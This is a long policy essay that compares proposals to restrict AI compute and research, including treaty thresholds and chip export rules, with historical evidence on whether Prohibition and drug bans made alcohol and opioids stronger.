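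For anyone who accepts that premise, looking for the exact size at which a data centre becomes dangerous isn't worth the risk. The argument leaves out the cost of enforcement, which rises as the limit falls because inspectors have to look for smaller clusters in more places. It also adds little independent support to the treaty, because Scher, Barnett and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

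Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, proposed a far looser cap in *How to not build AGI*, part of Keep the Future Human (2025). Governments would limit the total compute behind any model's output to 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which the model runs to 10^20 FLOP per second. Reporting would start at 10^25 FLOP. Aguirre would enforce the caps through security features in the chips, much like those Sastry and colleagues sketched, so only a handful of large companies would need to cooperate.

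Aguirre would also use liability to steer developers. A company whose system was highly capable, general and autonomous would be responsible for any harm the system caused, even if nobody could prove fault. Systems that lacked one of these properties could qualify for milder rules. A developer could therefore lower its legal risk by building, for example, a very capable tool for a single field, a substitute Aguirre would welcome.

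Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than the treaty's. If compute needs fall threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. Aguirre acknowledged that better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap, or make the amount of compute "largely irrelevant".

One participant in the debate over Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* defended a more gradual approach. Governments would start by monitoring compute and enforcing existing laws against AI developers, while negotiating international rules to stop the largest models until somebody had shown them to be safe. As a precedent, the participant cited the ban on CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals that were profitable and had many uses. However, industry could switch from CFCs to other chemicals, even if they cost more. Aguirre's narrow tools might be similar substitutes for some uses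 of AI, but not for a company trying to build the most capable general system.

### The objection to banning research

A ban on research could be very intrusive and still fail. Belrose put the chance of tyranny at 30–40% if a global pause worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with ours, at only 1–2%. By those estimates, a successful pause would be much more dangerous than misaligned AI. Scher and colleagues reasoned from a 10% chance of extinction, which they considered unacceptable. They also disagreed with Belrose about which course was more likely to end in tyranny. They argued that if a company builds a superintelligence it can control, perhaps one to ten people will hold unprecedented power with very little public oversight.

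They also noted that governments already conduct extensive surveillance and restrict the publication of nuclear research. That shows such powers are politically possible, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks governments already have too many of them.

Good evidence supports the doubt about enforcement, and some of it comes from a supporter of the ban. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out around half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls that amount of compute "effectively undetectable". The paper lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, surprise inspections and monitoring software on work computers. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of these for political repression,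 and is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

Scher answers that a ban could work without catching every experiment. Many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which is easier to find. If they tested a secret method on a registered cluster, inspectors could notice code that used no approved technique. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

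If progress slowed in proportion to effort, cutting effort to 10% would reduce a threefold annual gain to about 12%. The treaty's limit of 16 chips could then last 25 years instead of two and a half. One lucky discovery by a small group could cut that time short, so this is a better answer to the objection about large laboratories than to the one about small teams.

It also depends on skilled researchers remaining scarce. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any such treaty takes effect. These systems are easy to copy, and a secret project that had one would need chips but few human experts. A ban on human research would therefore achieve less the longer governments wait.

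### Designs that stop just short of the line

A sharp legal threshold gives companies a reason to design products just below it. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and a slightly weaker version for $29,000. If the law bans exports of the first but allows exports of the second, the maker loses $1,000 per export sale by weakening the chip and the full $30,000 by leaving it unchanged. We should therefore expect a cluster of products just under the threshold, most of which would otherwise have been slightly above it.

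Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the export rules of October 2022, and according to RAND it matched the performance of the banned H100. The Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia could still sell China the H20, because the rules limited a chip's computing performance but not how fast it could move data in and out of memory. The H20 had only about 15% of the H100's computing performance, but its memory was very fast, which is valuable for running models. RAND wanted the government to restrict the H20 too.

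Nvidia sold both chips openly, so a chip designed to stay just within the limit is not necessarily hard to monitor. Such designs do make the rule less effective than its wording suggests.

If officials can change a limit quickly, companies have less time to benefit from such designs. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could change the limits on training or clusters immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. By contrast, the Commerce Department took about a year to deal with the H800. Quick changes also make planning harder, because a company can't easily design a data centre around a limit that might fall next month.

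Layered compute thresholds reduce what a developer gains by staying just below one of them. A run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP would escape the treaty's ban, but inspectors would still read its code. To avoid inspection, the developer would have to shrink the run about a hundredfold, to below 10^22 FLOP. The treaty also counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed, and treats networked chips that work together as one cluster even if they are in different buildings. Barnett likewise suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to split a large run among them.

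A limit on capability itself would deal with the problem more directly, because developers could not get around it with a more efficient algorithm. Scher and colleagues would have preferred one, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Governments that want to stop a dangerous model before it exists therefore have to limit compute instead.

### Where the three views part

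Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether bans make products stronger at all. The critics' comparison to bans on alcohol and drugs is much weaker if stronger alcohol and drugs spread mainly for other reasons. RAND's argument about chips does not depend on the answer.

People also disagree about what to compare chips with. According to Barnett, a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The finished model is like a drug, compact and easy to copy, while the chips are more like a precursor, a chemical ingredient that governments control separately from the drug. If that comparison is better, we should learn more from the history of precursor controls than from Prohibition.

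The critics expect developers who are short of chips to improve algorithmic efficiency faster, while RAND expects them to make slower progress because they can run fewer experiments. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research either way, because they expect dangerous progress in both cases.

Whether training across many small sites is practical matters more to them. If it works well over ordinary network connections, a ban on further research may come too late, because leading companies and smaller groups already publish their methods. If it stays slow and awkward, anyone who wants a frontier model will still need a large site that inspectors can find.

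Finally, the views depend on different assumptions about how well governments can find covert developers. The critics' prediction holds only if many serious projects stay hidden. The view that restriction mainly slows AI work holds if hidden projects are small and run late. Scher and colleagues need governments to find nearly all hidden projects, because they believe a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone.

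## Did bans make alcohol and drugs stronger?

American Prohibition is the best-known test of the claim that bans make products stronger, and one of the few with a clear beginning and end. A constitutional amendment prohibited making and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920, and another repealed it in December 1933. The claim is harder to test with drugs, because most of the relevant bans are still in force and some legal products have become stronger too.

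### Beer gave way to spirits

Mark Thornton's 1991 Cato Institute paper takes the usual price figures from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported Prohibition and wanted to show that it had made drinking expensive. By Fisher's figures, the price of beer rose by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by 270%, so beer's price relative to spirits more than doubled. The theory predicts this when the cost of evading the police depends on bulk. It does not explain why brandy's price rose more than that of spirits, since brandy is about as strong as whiskey and no harder to hide.

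Thornton reported that Americans spent roughly equal amounts on beer and spirits before the ban, and that spending then moved heavily to spirits. His main source was the economist Clark Warburton, whose 1932 book is still the basis of most estimates. Levine and Reinarman (1991), in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, combined Warburton's estimates with longer historical series. The table gives their figures in US gallons of pure alcohol a year for each person aged 15 or over. The last column, the share of alcohol that came from spirits, is calculated from the others.

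| Year | Spirits | Wine | Beer | Total | Spirits' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1915 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1925 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 64% |
| 1930 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1935 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 47% |
| 1945 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 35% |

Spirits' share of the alcohol Americans drank nearly doubled, mostly because people drank much less beer. Between 1915 and 1925, the alcohol people drank as beer fell by 1.2 gallons per person, while the alcohol they drank as spirits rose by only 0.1 gallons. If beer stayed at about 5% alcohol, the average strength of all alcoholic drinks consumed rose from about 7.5% in 1915 to about 13.5% in 1930. This 80% increase could have happened without any individual drink becoming stronger.

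Thornton thought that individual drinks became stronger as well. He wrote that most estimates put the potency of Prohibition-era products at "150+ percent" of the level before or after. For this he cites only a 1963 popular history by Henry Lee, which mentions beer with 19% alcohol and spirits with 85%. These examples show that some people made very strong drinks, but they don't show how strong the typical drink was. Later writers have also misread the figure. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* reports that potency "increased 150 percent", which would make drinks two and a half times as strong rather than one and a half times.

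Even where bootleggers sold stronger liquor, people did not necessarily drink it at that strength. Smugglers care about strength during transport, but customers can dilute the liquor afterward. Levine and Reinarman trace the fashion for martinis and other mixed drinks partly to Prohibition, when spirits were the easiest alcohol to get.

Prohibition almost certainly caused the move to spirits. Americans had been switching from spirits to beer for decades before the ban. Between 1850 and 1915, according to Levine and Reinarman, the alcohol they drank as spirits fell from 1.6 gallons per person to 0.8, while the alcohol they drank as beer rose from 0.1 to 1.5. The trend reversed during Prohibition and resumed afterward. By 1935 Americans got as much alcohol from beer as from spirits, and by 1945 they got about 50% more from beer.

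Bulk may not have been the whole reason for the shift toward stronger drinks. Warburton estimated that between 1911–14 and 1927–30, beer drinking per person fell by about 70% and spirits rose by about 10%, but wine rose by about 65%. Wine is much bulkier than whiskey for the same amount of alcohol, so if bulk were the only factor, wine drinking should have fallen too. In *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a 2006 journal article reprinted by Skeptic, the historian Jack Blocker gave the likely explanation that the law failed to ban grape concentrate, which buyers could turn into wine at home. Doctors and hospitals, which could still supply alcohol legally, doubled their sales of liquor between 1923 and 1931. People switched to whatever alcohol was easiest to get, which was not always the most compact.

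### What the government could no longer see

Prohibition scattered the alcohol industry. In 1916 the United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had none. The number of distilleries fell by 85%, and most of those left produced little but industrial alcohol. As Blocker pointed out, production passed to small domestic producers, the opposite of what usually happens as an industry develops. Retailing scattered too. Thornton cites an estimate that Rochester, New York, had two illegal bars for every saloon the ban had closed. Towns had used licences to keep bars away from schools and churches, but they lost that power because illegal bars operated without licences.

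The government also lost its records of alcohol sales. Federal revenue from spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929. Officials had known from taxed sales how much people were drinking and in what form, but after 1920 economists had to infer both. Warburton's *The Economic Aspects of Prohibition* sets out three methods, which use the sources of production, death rates, and arrests for drunkenness.

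Of these, only the production estimate can separate beer from spirits. Deaths and arrests are evidence that people drank, but not of what they drank. They can also be misleading about how much people drank. If bootleg liquor contained poisons, each gallon would have killed more people, so estimates based on deaths would be too high. The number of arrests also depends on how strict the police are.

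Fisher defended the ban by arguing that arrests had risen because bootleg liquor was so concentrated and poisonous that a tenth of the usual quantity made people equally drunk. Thornton quotes this as evidence of higher potency, but no liquor can contain ten times as much alcohol as ordinary whiskey. Fisher was also explaining away statistics that weakened his case.

### How much less people drank

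By most estimates, drinking fell sharply at the start of Prohibition and then partly recovered. Using statistics on deaths, mental health and crime, Miron and Zwiebel found in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years. Warburton estimated that consumption in the later 1920s was about 20% below its 1911–14 level. Levine and Reinarman's table implies a fall of nearly 40% from 1915 to 1930.

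Prohibition did not necessarily cause the fall in drinking that occurred during it. By early 1919 the federal government had raised the tax on a gallon of spirits from $1.10 to $6.40, and deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis had started falling before the ban. In *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), Miron tried to account for other influences and concluded that the ban had a "modest and possibly even a positive effect" on how much people drank. He also noted that no data exist on prices or quantities for the period, so Fisher's prices are at best scattered quotations. But in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (2004), Dills and Miron compared death rates across states and estimated that the national ban reduced cirrhosis by about 10–20%, while state bans had done very little.

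Blocker is more favourable to the ban than Thornton or Miron. When tax records resumed after repeal, people were drinking 1.2 gallons of alcohol a year, less than half the level before Prohibition, partly because the Depression had left them with less money. But drinking stayed below its old peak through the prosperous 1950s and did not pass it until the early 1970s, which Blocker takes as evidence that Prohibition changed habits. Hall, in *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition*, also rejects the lesson that prohibition always fails, and argues that partial bans can bring large health benefits with acceptable drawbacks.

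The ban therefore probably reduced total drinking, at least in its early years, while making the remaining alcohol stronger and its use harder to observe. Less strict rules might have reduced drinking as much. Levine and Reinarman noted that ordinary regulation in the 1930s and early 1940s kept drinking about as low as Prohibition had, with fewer bad side effects. They also cited Australia, where a series of controls reduced total drinking and substantially reduced the drinking of spirits. Cirrhosis deaths there fell from 9.15 per 100,000 people in 1912 to 3.83 in 1933. Australians did not move to stronger drink, and sales remained legal and countable.

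### From pills to heroin

Cowan, who later ran NORML, a group that campaigns to legalise cannabis, stated the iron law in 1986: "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". The claim stayed mostly in political writing until 2017, when the public-health lawyers Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis revived it in the *International Journal of Drug Policy*. They argued that American efforts to cut off the supply of opioids had moved users from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that takes up far less space for the same effect. According to Undark, other researchers cited the article more than 200 times in the next six years.

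The best evidence on the move from pills to heroin concerns OxyContin, a brand of the painkiller oxycodone. Many people misused it by crushing the pills, and in August 2010 the manufacturer replaced them with a version that was hard to crush. The Drug Enforcement Administration had warned that such changes might push people toward heroin. Heroin deaths rose by 45% between 2010 and 2011.

That coincidence alone would prove little, because heroin was also getting cheaper. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* cites a study showing that the inflation-adjusted price of a gram of pure heroin fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008, well before the new pill. For this reason, *The Opioid/Overdose Crisis as a Dialectics of Pain, Despair, and One-Sided Struggle* treats the restrictions on pills as probably only one of several causes.

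Two groups of economists tried to separate the effect of the new OxyContin pill from that of cheaper heroin. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states where many people had misused OxyContin before 2010 with states where few had. A national fall in heroin prices should have affected all of these states, whereas the new pill should have mattered more where misuse had been common. Heroin deaths rose faster in the high-misuse states, and the three economists attributed as much as 80% of the threefold national increase in heroin deaths since 2010 to the new pill.

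Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, looked for the month when each trend changed and found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing the following month. Heroin deaths rose more in places where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. They found no reduction in total deaths from the two kinds of drug, because a heroin death offset each death that reformulated OxyContin prevented.

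These results are strong evidence that restricting one form of a drug can send people to another. Cheap heroin probably made the move much easier, so the new pill might have done less harm when heroin was more expensive. Only a small percentage of people who misuse prescription opioids go on to heroin, although about 75% of people who start using heroin have misused prescription opioids first, according to the US government study *Trends in Deaths Involving Heroin and Synthetic Opioids Excluding Methadone*.

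The OxyContin case fits Cowan's mechanism less well than Beletsky and Davis suggested. Nobody banned OxyContin, and smugglers didn't need a smaller package. Users lost a product they liked and switched to the nearest substitute, heroin, which was already illegal. The biggest change was that less was known about the drug being used. OxyContin pills had fixed doses and were sold through pharmacies, while street heroin came in unknown strengths from dealers who kept no records.

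### Fentanyl and the objections

Fentanyl looks like a much better case for the iron law. The drug researcher Daniel Ciccarone estimated that all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit in ten industrial barrels. In British Columbia, testing has found fentanyl in more than 85% of people who have died from drug toxicity since 2018. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* calls fentanyl's replacement of heroin there a prime example of the law.

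But heroin had been illegal for generations before fentanyl replaced it, so a ban alone cannot explain the timing of the change. Sarah Mars, who worked with Ciccarone, told Undark that compactness helps smugglers but that fentanyl had other advantages. Heroin comes from poppies, which need open fields and suitable weather, while fentanyl can be made in a laboratory anywhere and at lower cost. It is also hard to tell from other plain white powders. Illegal producers would want a cheaper supply even if the police never searched shipments.

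Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford, told Undark that the iron law is an "opinion with no empirical foundation". He pointed out that cannabis became stronger in the United States as many states legalised it, and that cigarette makers add nicotine to a legal product to make more money. High-dose painkillers were legal when they spread in the 1990s. He thinks drugs get stronger because stronger drugs are more profitable, whether or not they are legal.

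These examples show that products can become stronger without a ban, so rising strength in an illegal market is weak evidence for the iron law. They don't show that a ban has no effect of its own. To measure that effect, we would need to know whether cannabis strength rose faster under prohibition than after legalisation, and Humphreys's examples don't settle that.

Jonathan Caulkins, who studies drug policy at Carnegie Mellon University, called the law "bogus". Much of the fentanyl that Mexican traffickers send to the United States comes in 120-milligram pills, of which only about 2 milligrams is fentanyl and the rest is filler. If saving space mattered so much, Caulkins argued, the traffickers would carry the pure drug across the border and make the pills there.

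This is good evidence that traffickers do not make their product as compact as they can, but weaker evidence that compactness played no part in the move from heroin. Fentanyl is roughly fifty times as strong as heroin by weight, so a pill with 2 milligrams of it has about the same effect as 100 milligrams of pure heroin. Even with its filler, the pill takes up little more room than the heroin would. Traffickers seem to have moved to a much stronger drug and then used some of the space they saved to ship a product ready for sale.

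Caulkins also said that strict enforcement can raise prices and lower purity. A dealer who loses half his supply can keep serving the same customers by adding filler, which makes the product weaker. Dealers have also mixed fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that was cheaper and, in much of the country, still legal. Undark describes this as a possible counterexample to the law, because the retail product was weaker but still harmed people. Some users in Philadelphia and Tijuana told researchers that xylazine restored qualities they had missed since fentanyl displaced heroin, so dealers may have been responding to users' tastes as well as to the police.

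Defenders of the iron law concede much of this. Beletsky called it a useful "rule of thumb" but "not an ironclad law". Davis said that he and Beletsky had never claimed that prohibition was the only cause of stronger drugs, or that the rule applied to every substance. Peter Reuter, a drug-policy researcher at the University of Maryland, thinks it describes a real tendency but would rather call it "a copper law". He noted that there was little apparent demand for fentanyl at first, which supports the law. If customers did not ask for the stronger drug, sellers must have had their own reasons to supply it, though lower cost would explain their choice as well as easier smuggling would.

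A tendency for bans to make alcohol and drugs stronger is much harder to refute than a law that they always do. Its supporters can count a rise in potency after a crackdown as confirmation and call a fall an exception. The tendency can be tested only if someone says in advance which markets it should apply to.

Experts also disagree about whether enforcement reduced total harm. Caulkins said that efforts to control illegal fentanyl before 2014 had probably saved lives. But a study in Marion County, Indiana, found that fatal overdoses rose near places where police had seized opioids, and stayed higher for three weeks. Jennifer Carroll, one of its authors, attributed the deaths less to potency than to people losing a familiar supplier and no longer knowing how much to take. A three-week increase near seizures does not show how seizures affect the whole market, but it is evidence that disruption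 can be dangerous even if no drug gets stronger.

### Nitazenes and orphines

The newest case is easier to date because governments banned whole families of drugs at known times. In 2018, the DEA temporarily banned all close chemical relatives of fentanyl. In 2019, American laboratories first detected nitazenes, synthetic opioids that can be even stronger than fentanyl. David Zhu, a drug-supply researcher quoted by Green (2026) in *We keep trying the same failed strategy to reduce overdoses*, thinks the ban created the opening for nitazenes. They then spread quickly. In *Temporal and geographical patterns of nitazene detections in drug samples and biospecimens*, Zhu, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2026) found that the number of positive blood or other body samples in one laboratory programme rose from 11 in 2019 to 113 in 2024.

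China, where much of the supply originated, banned ten common nitazenes in 2024 and the entire class in July 2025. Moens (2026), in *Beyond Nitazenes*, examined records from the DEA's national network of forensic laboratories. Reports of nitazenes almost halved in 2025. In Ohio they fell from 761 to 188, and in Florida from 190 to 85. Meanwhile, national reports of orphines, another family of strong synthetic opioids, rose from 17 to 165.

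Orphines appear to have replaced nitazenes only in part, despite the almost tenfold increase in orphine reports. Orphine reports rose by 148 nationwide, while nitazene reports fell by 678 in Ohio and Florida alone, so the increase was less than a quarter of the decline in those two states. Fentanyl, which still kills far more Americans than either family, may have made up some of the rest.

The early numbers may understate the substitution. Laboratories find a new drug more readily once they know to look for it, and reports count samples rather than doses, though a stronger sample may hold more doses. Orphines also kept spreading in 2026. In Tennessee, deaths involving them reached 13 by December 2025 and 71 by November 2026. The 2025 figures show only that replacement was far from complete in the first year.

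The July ban also may not account for all of the change. The 2025 totals include six months before it took effect, so the narrower 2024 ban probably explains part of the decline. Experts told Moens that the Chinese bans played a large role, but local measures may have helped. Demand may also have fallen. *Weekly Briefing Issue 272* (2026), published in February by NDEWS, the American early-warning network for drugs, reported that online users' opinion of nitazenes had become more negative as overdoses declined.

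Orphines were also on the recreational market before July 2025, having entered it in 2020 with a drug called brorphine, according to CFSRE (2026), an American forensic research centre. Green notes that authorities first linked orphines to American overdose deaths in July 2025, the month of China's ban. Somebody must have made and shipped those drugs earlier, perhaps because they expected the ban or for other reasons. The United States permanently banned fentanyl's chemical relatives the same month, but that is unlikely to be why they made them, since temporary rules had already banned those relatives for years.

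Orphines are extremely strong, though not clearly stronger than the nitazenes they replaced. Moens describes cychlorphine, the most common recent orphine, as about ten times as potent as fentanyl. *Cychlorphine* (Kusko and Aldy, 2026) says only that experts think it is at least as potent as fentanyl. Some nitazenes are also many times stronger than fentanyl. The law explains the switch better than a need to reduce bulk does, because China had banned nitazenes but not yet orphines. Bryce Pardo of the United Nations drugs office told Moens that producers want to make quick money "without breaking the law".

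The substitute was much harder to detect, at least at first. Kusko and Aldy report that standard hospital urine tests miss cychlorphine, as do the test strips people use to check drugs for fentanyl or nitazenes. In one case they describe, a hospital test found no opioids in a young overdose patient, and only a specialised laboratory identified the drug in the patient's blood. Detection improves as laboratories learn what to look for, but worsens again when producers move to another family of drugs.

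China banned all orphines from 1 October 2026 (Xinhua, *China tightens control over orphine-related substances*, 2026). Two months later, it is too early to measure the result. Reuter told Moens he saw no particular reason to expect the market to settle. If he is right, another drug family should start appearing in laboratory reports in 2027, and it will matter whether it is reported nearly as often as nitazenes were at their peak.

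Users can also return to older drugs. Britain banned nearly all new recreational drugs as a class in 2016, and *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (2026) examined fifteen years of British deaths. After the ban, users of new stimulants appear to have gone back to cocaine, and deaths in which tests found cocaine rose sharply. Many German users also returned to older drugs after a similar law. The timing does not prove that the British ban caused the additional deaths. If it did, the substitute was more dangerous and easier to detect, because every toxicology laboratory can test for cocaine.

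### Which version survives

Prohibition does not support the claim in Cowan's original law that potency increases with enforcement. The Bureau of Prohibition's annual budget tripled during the 1920s, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million. If Cowan were right, drinkers should have moved further toward spirits as the decade went on. Warburton estimated that between 1921 and 1929 spirits drinking rose by 520% and beer drinking by 463%, so the balance between them hardly changed. In Levine and Reinarman's figures, spirits' share even fell, from 64% in 1925 to 60% in 1930. Most of the move to spirits came with the ban itself, and tripling the enforcement budget added little.

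The evidence better supports a narrower claim that illegal trade shifts toward stronger versions of a product when a ban makes large volumes costly to supply and customers will accept the stronger version. Evidence from alcohol supports this well, and evidence from fentanyl supports it in part.

The broadest claim has the most support. It is that when a rule covers one form of a product, some of the trade moves to the nearest form that the rule does not cover or the police cannot easily stop. That form might be whiskey, homemade wine, heroin, an orphine or cocaine, and it is not necessarily the most potent one available. Anyone applying this to chips should therefore look first at what a restriction leaves out, and only then at what is most compact.

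Almost all of these substitutes existed before the restriction. Distillers had made whiskey for centuries, and dealers were already selling heroin and cocaine. CFSRE traces the orphines to pharmaceutical research in the 1960s and 1970s, although chemists first made brorphine itself only around 2018. So the history is good evidence that people facing a ban will adopt available alternatives, but much weaker evidence that scarcity makes people invent better ones. For AI, the available alternatives would include published efficient methods and known ways to split a training run.

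## What happened when governments controlled drug ingredients

Chips are an input to AI, so controls on drug ingredients may be a closer parallel to chip restrictions than Prohibition, which banned a finished product. Drug producers buy chemicals that also have legal uses, and governments can try to stop the sale at the factory. In Brookings' *The radical challenge synthetic opioids pose for drug policy*, Jonathan Caulkins explained why stopping these sales might work better than destroying crops. Hundreds of thousands of peasants grow drug crops, so removing ten thousand growers barely affects the supply. Far fewer companies make the chemicals for synthetic drugs, so a government that took them by surprise could cause a shortage. But he added that the chemicals are not especially hard to make or find elsewhere.

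Advanced chips are extremely hard to make, which should help a chip control last longer. But a drug producer who loses his supplier has to stop when his ingredients run out, while a developer who can't buy new chips can keep training models on the old ones for years.

### The fentanyl shortage

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in fifteen years and peaked at 76,000 in 2023. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) suggested that a major disruption of the illegal trade had caused a sharp drop in deaths. Official calendar-year totals, which Liu (2026) cited in testimony to Congress, show a similar fall, from 72,776 deaths in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024.

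Dealers who run short of a drug often dilute it instead of raising the price, so falling purity can indicate a shortage. Petrova (2026), in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*, reports that the average purity of fentanyl powder seized by American authorities fell from a peak of about 25% in early 2023 to about 11% by the end of 2024. The number of fentanyl seizures in forensic laboratory records fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Reduced police effort seems unlikely to explain the drop in seizures, because fentanyl was a prominent political issue at the time.

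Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, also searched Reddit's fentanyl forum for the word "drought". They found it in 18 of 13,682 threads (one in 760) from January 2020 to June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (one in 28) from then until October 2024. They acknowledged that Reddit users are not typical of people who take fentanyl, but better data were scarce. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) stopped giving outside analysts its detailed records of drug prices and purity in 2017, and the government had already ended a programme of interviews with people under arrest.

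The main clue to where the shortage began came from Canada. Mexican traffickers send finished fentanyl to the United States, while Canadian producers mostly import the chemicals and make the drug themselves. Trouble among Mexican cartels, or tighter policing of the US border, should have had little effect on Canada. Yet Canadian opioid deaths and hospital admissions both began falling in the third quarter of 2023. Producers in both Mexico and Canada depend on chemicals from China, so Vangelov and colleagues concluded that the disruption was "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". They had no unaffected country to use as a control group, and they warned that "we should not assume that the reductions will continue much longer".

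### The dispute over the cause

China acted against the chemical trade. After Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, Chinese authorities arrested about 300 people and restricted about 55 more substances, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026). The Chinese embassy told the newspaper that the government had shut 286 companies by August 2025. The DEA reported that some Chinese suppliers had grown wary of foreign buyers and many Mexican producers had trouble getting key chemicals in 2024.

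However, American deaths began to fall months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, a co-author of the study, suspects that China started its crackdown before announcing it. A former American official recalls months of quiet diplomacy before the summit (Carnegie India, 2026), but that does not show that enforcement had begun. Vanda Felbab-Brown of Brookings doubts Humphreys's explanation, because relations were still tense in mid-2023 and Beijing would have wanted to publicise a crackdown. China had also suspended cooperation on drugs in 2022. Chinese controls therefore explain the shortage of 2024 better than its beginning.

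Other critics doubt that weaker fentanyl caused the fall in deaths. In *Fentanyl Purity and Overdose Decline* (2026), Nabarun Dasgupta, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, and his team repeated the purity analysis for four regions of the United States. While purity was rising, it was modestly associated with deaths in the West but did not track increases in deaths in most regions. When purity and deaths later fell together, unrelated economic indicators that followed the same pattern over time showed the same association with deaths. Two things that decline over the same year tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. This seriously weakens the statistical evidence linking purity to deaths, but it does not explain why users complained of a drought.

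According to the notes to the team's dataset, *Data and code from: Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (2026), DEA laboratories began giving priority to samples of at least 800 grams in 2023. Large samples tend to be purer, so this change should have raised measured purity. It makes the purity figures less reliable but can't easily explain why they fell by more than half.

Reuter, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, later considered several rival explanations in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* (Midgette and Reuter, 2026). The paper found that deaths involving fentanyl fell by about 50% between June 2023 and August 2025, while other overdose deaths stayed at roughly 21,000 to 22,000 a year. So whatever changed was probably specific to fentanyl, which counts against broad explanations such as the end of the pandemic.

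From 2023, pharmacies could sell naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, without a prescription. But the share of emergency cases in which someone had given it before the ambulance arrived rose only from about 16% to 20%, and much of that rise probably came from better record-keeping. Congress made it easier to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, and the number of prescribers each month rose from about 42,000 to nearly 54,000, but the number of patients hardly changed.

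Midgette and Reuter thought changes in the drugs themselves were a more promising explanation. Dealers were adding the sedative xylazine to more of their fentanyl, and in one set of interviews 46 of 52 users said they had responded by taking less, changing how they took it or stopping. Many of the people at greatest risk had already died, but the researchers found little evidence that this explained such a sudden fall. They concluded that several causes had almost certainly combined, but that the decline was still largely a puzzle.

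According to a Cato Institute summary, Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal think deaths may simply have been returning to their long-term trend after an unusually bad period during the pandemic. Both that return and a fentanyl shortage could have contributed to the fall. A shortage probably did reduce deaths, and Chinese controls may have prolonged it, but nobody has shown how much of the fall the shortage or the controls caused.

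The shortage may now be easing. *'It's scary!' DEA's Florida drug lab sounds alarm* (LaGrone, June 2026) reported that fentanyl and its much stronger relative carfentanil were appearing in alarming numbers at the DEA's Miami laboratory, though a rise at one laboratory need not mean a national one. A wider return of carfentanil would fit the iron law quite well, since a producer short of ingredients could presumably supply more doses by making a stronger drug. It would also show how briefly a ban can work. According to Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction*, China controlled carfentanil in 2017, and American overdose deaths dipped in 2018 before rising again in 2019.

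### Methamphetamine and cocaine

The best-measured shortage began in mid-1995, when the US government cut the supply of a main ingredient of methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) used Californian data to track the market before and after. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen. Producers had found other ingredients and distributors, according to a DEA account published by the US Office of Justice Programs. Harold Pollack, who later co-wrote the fentanyl study, called the benefits "rather fleeting" in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

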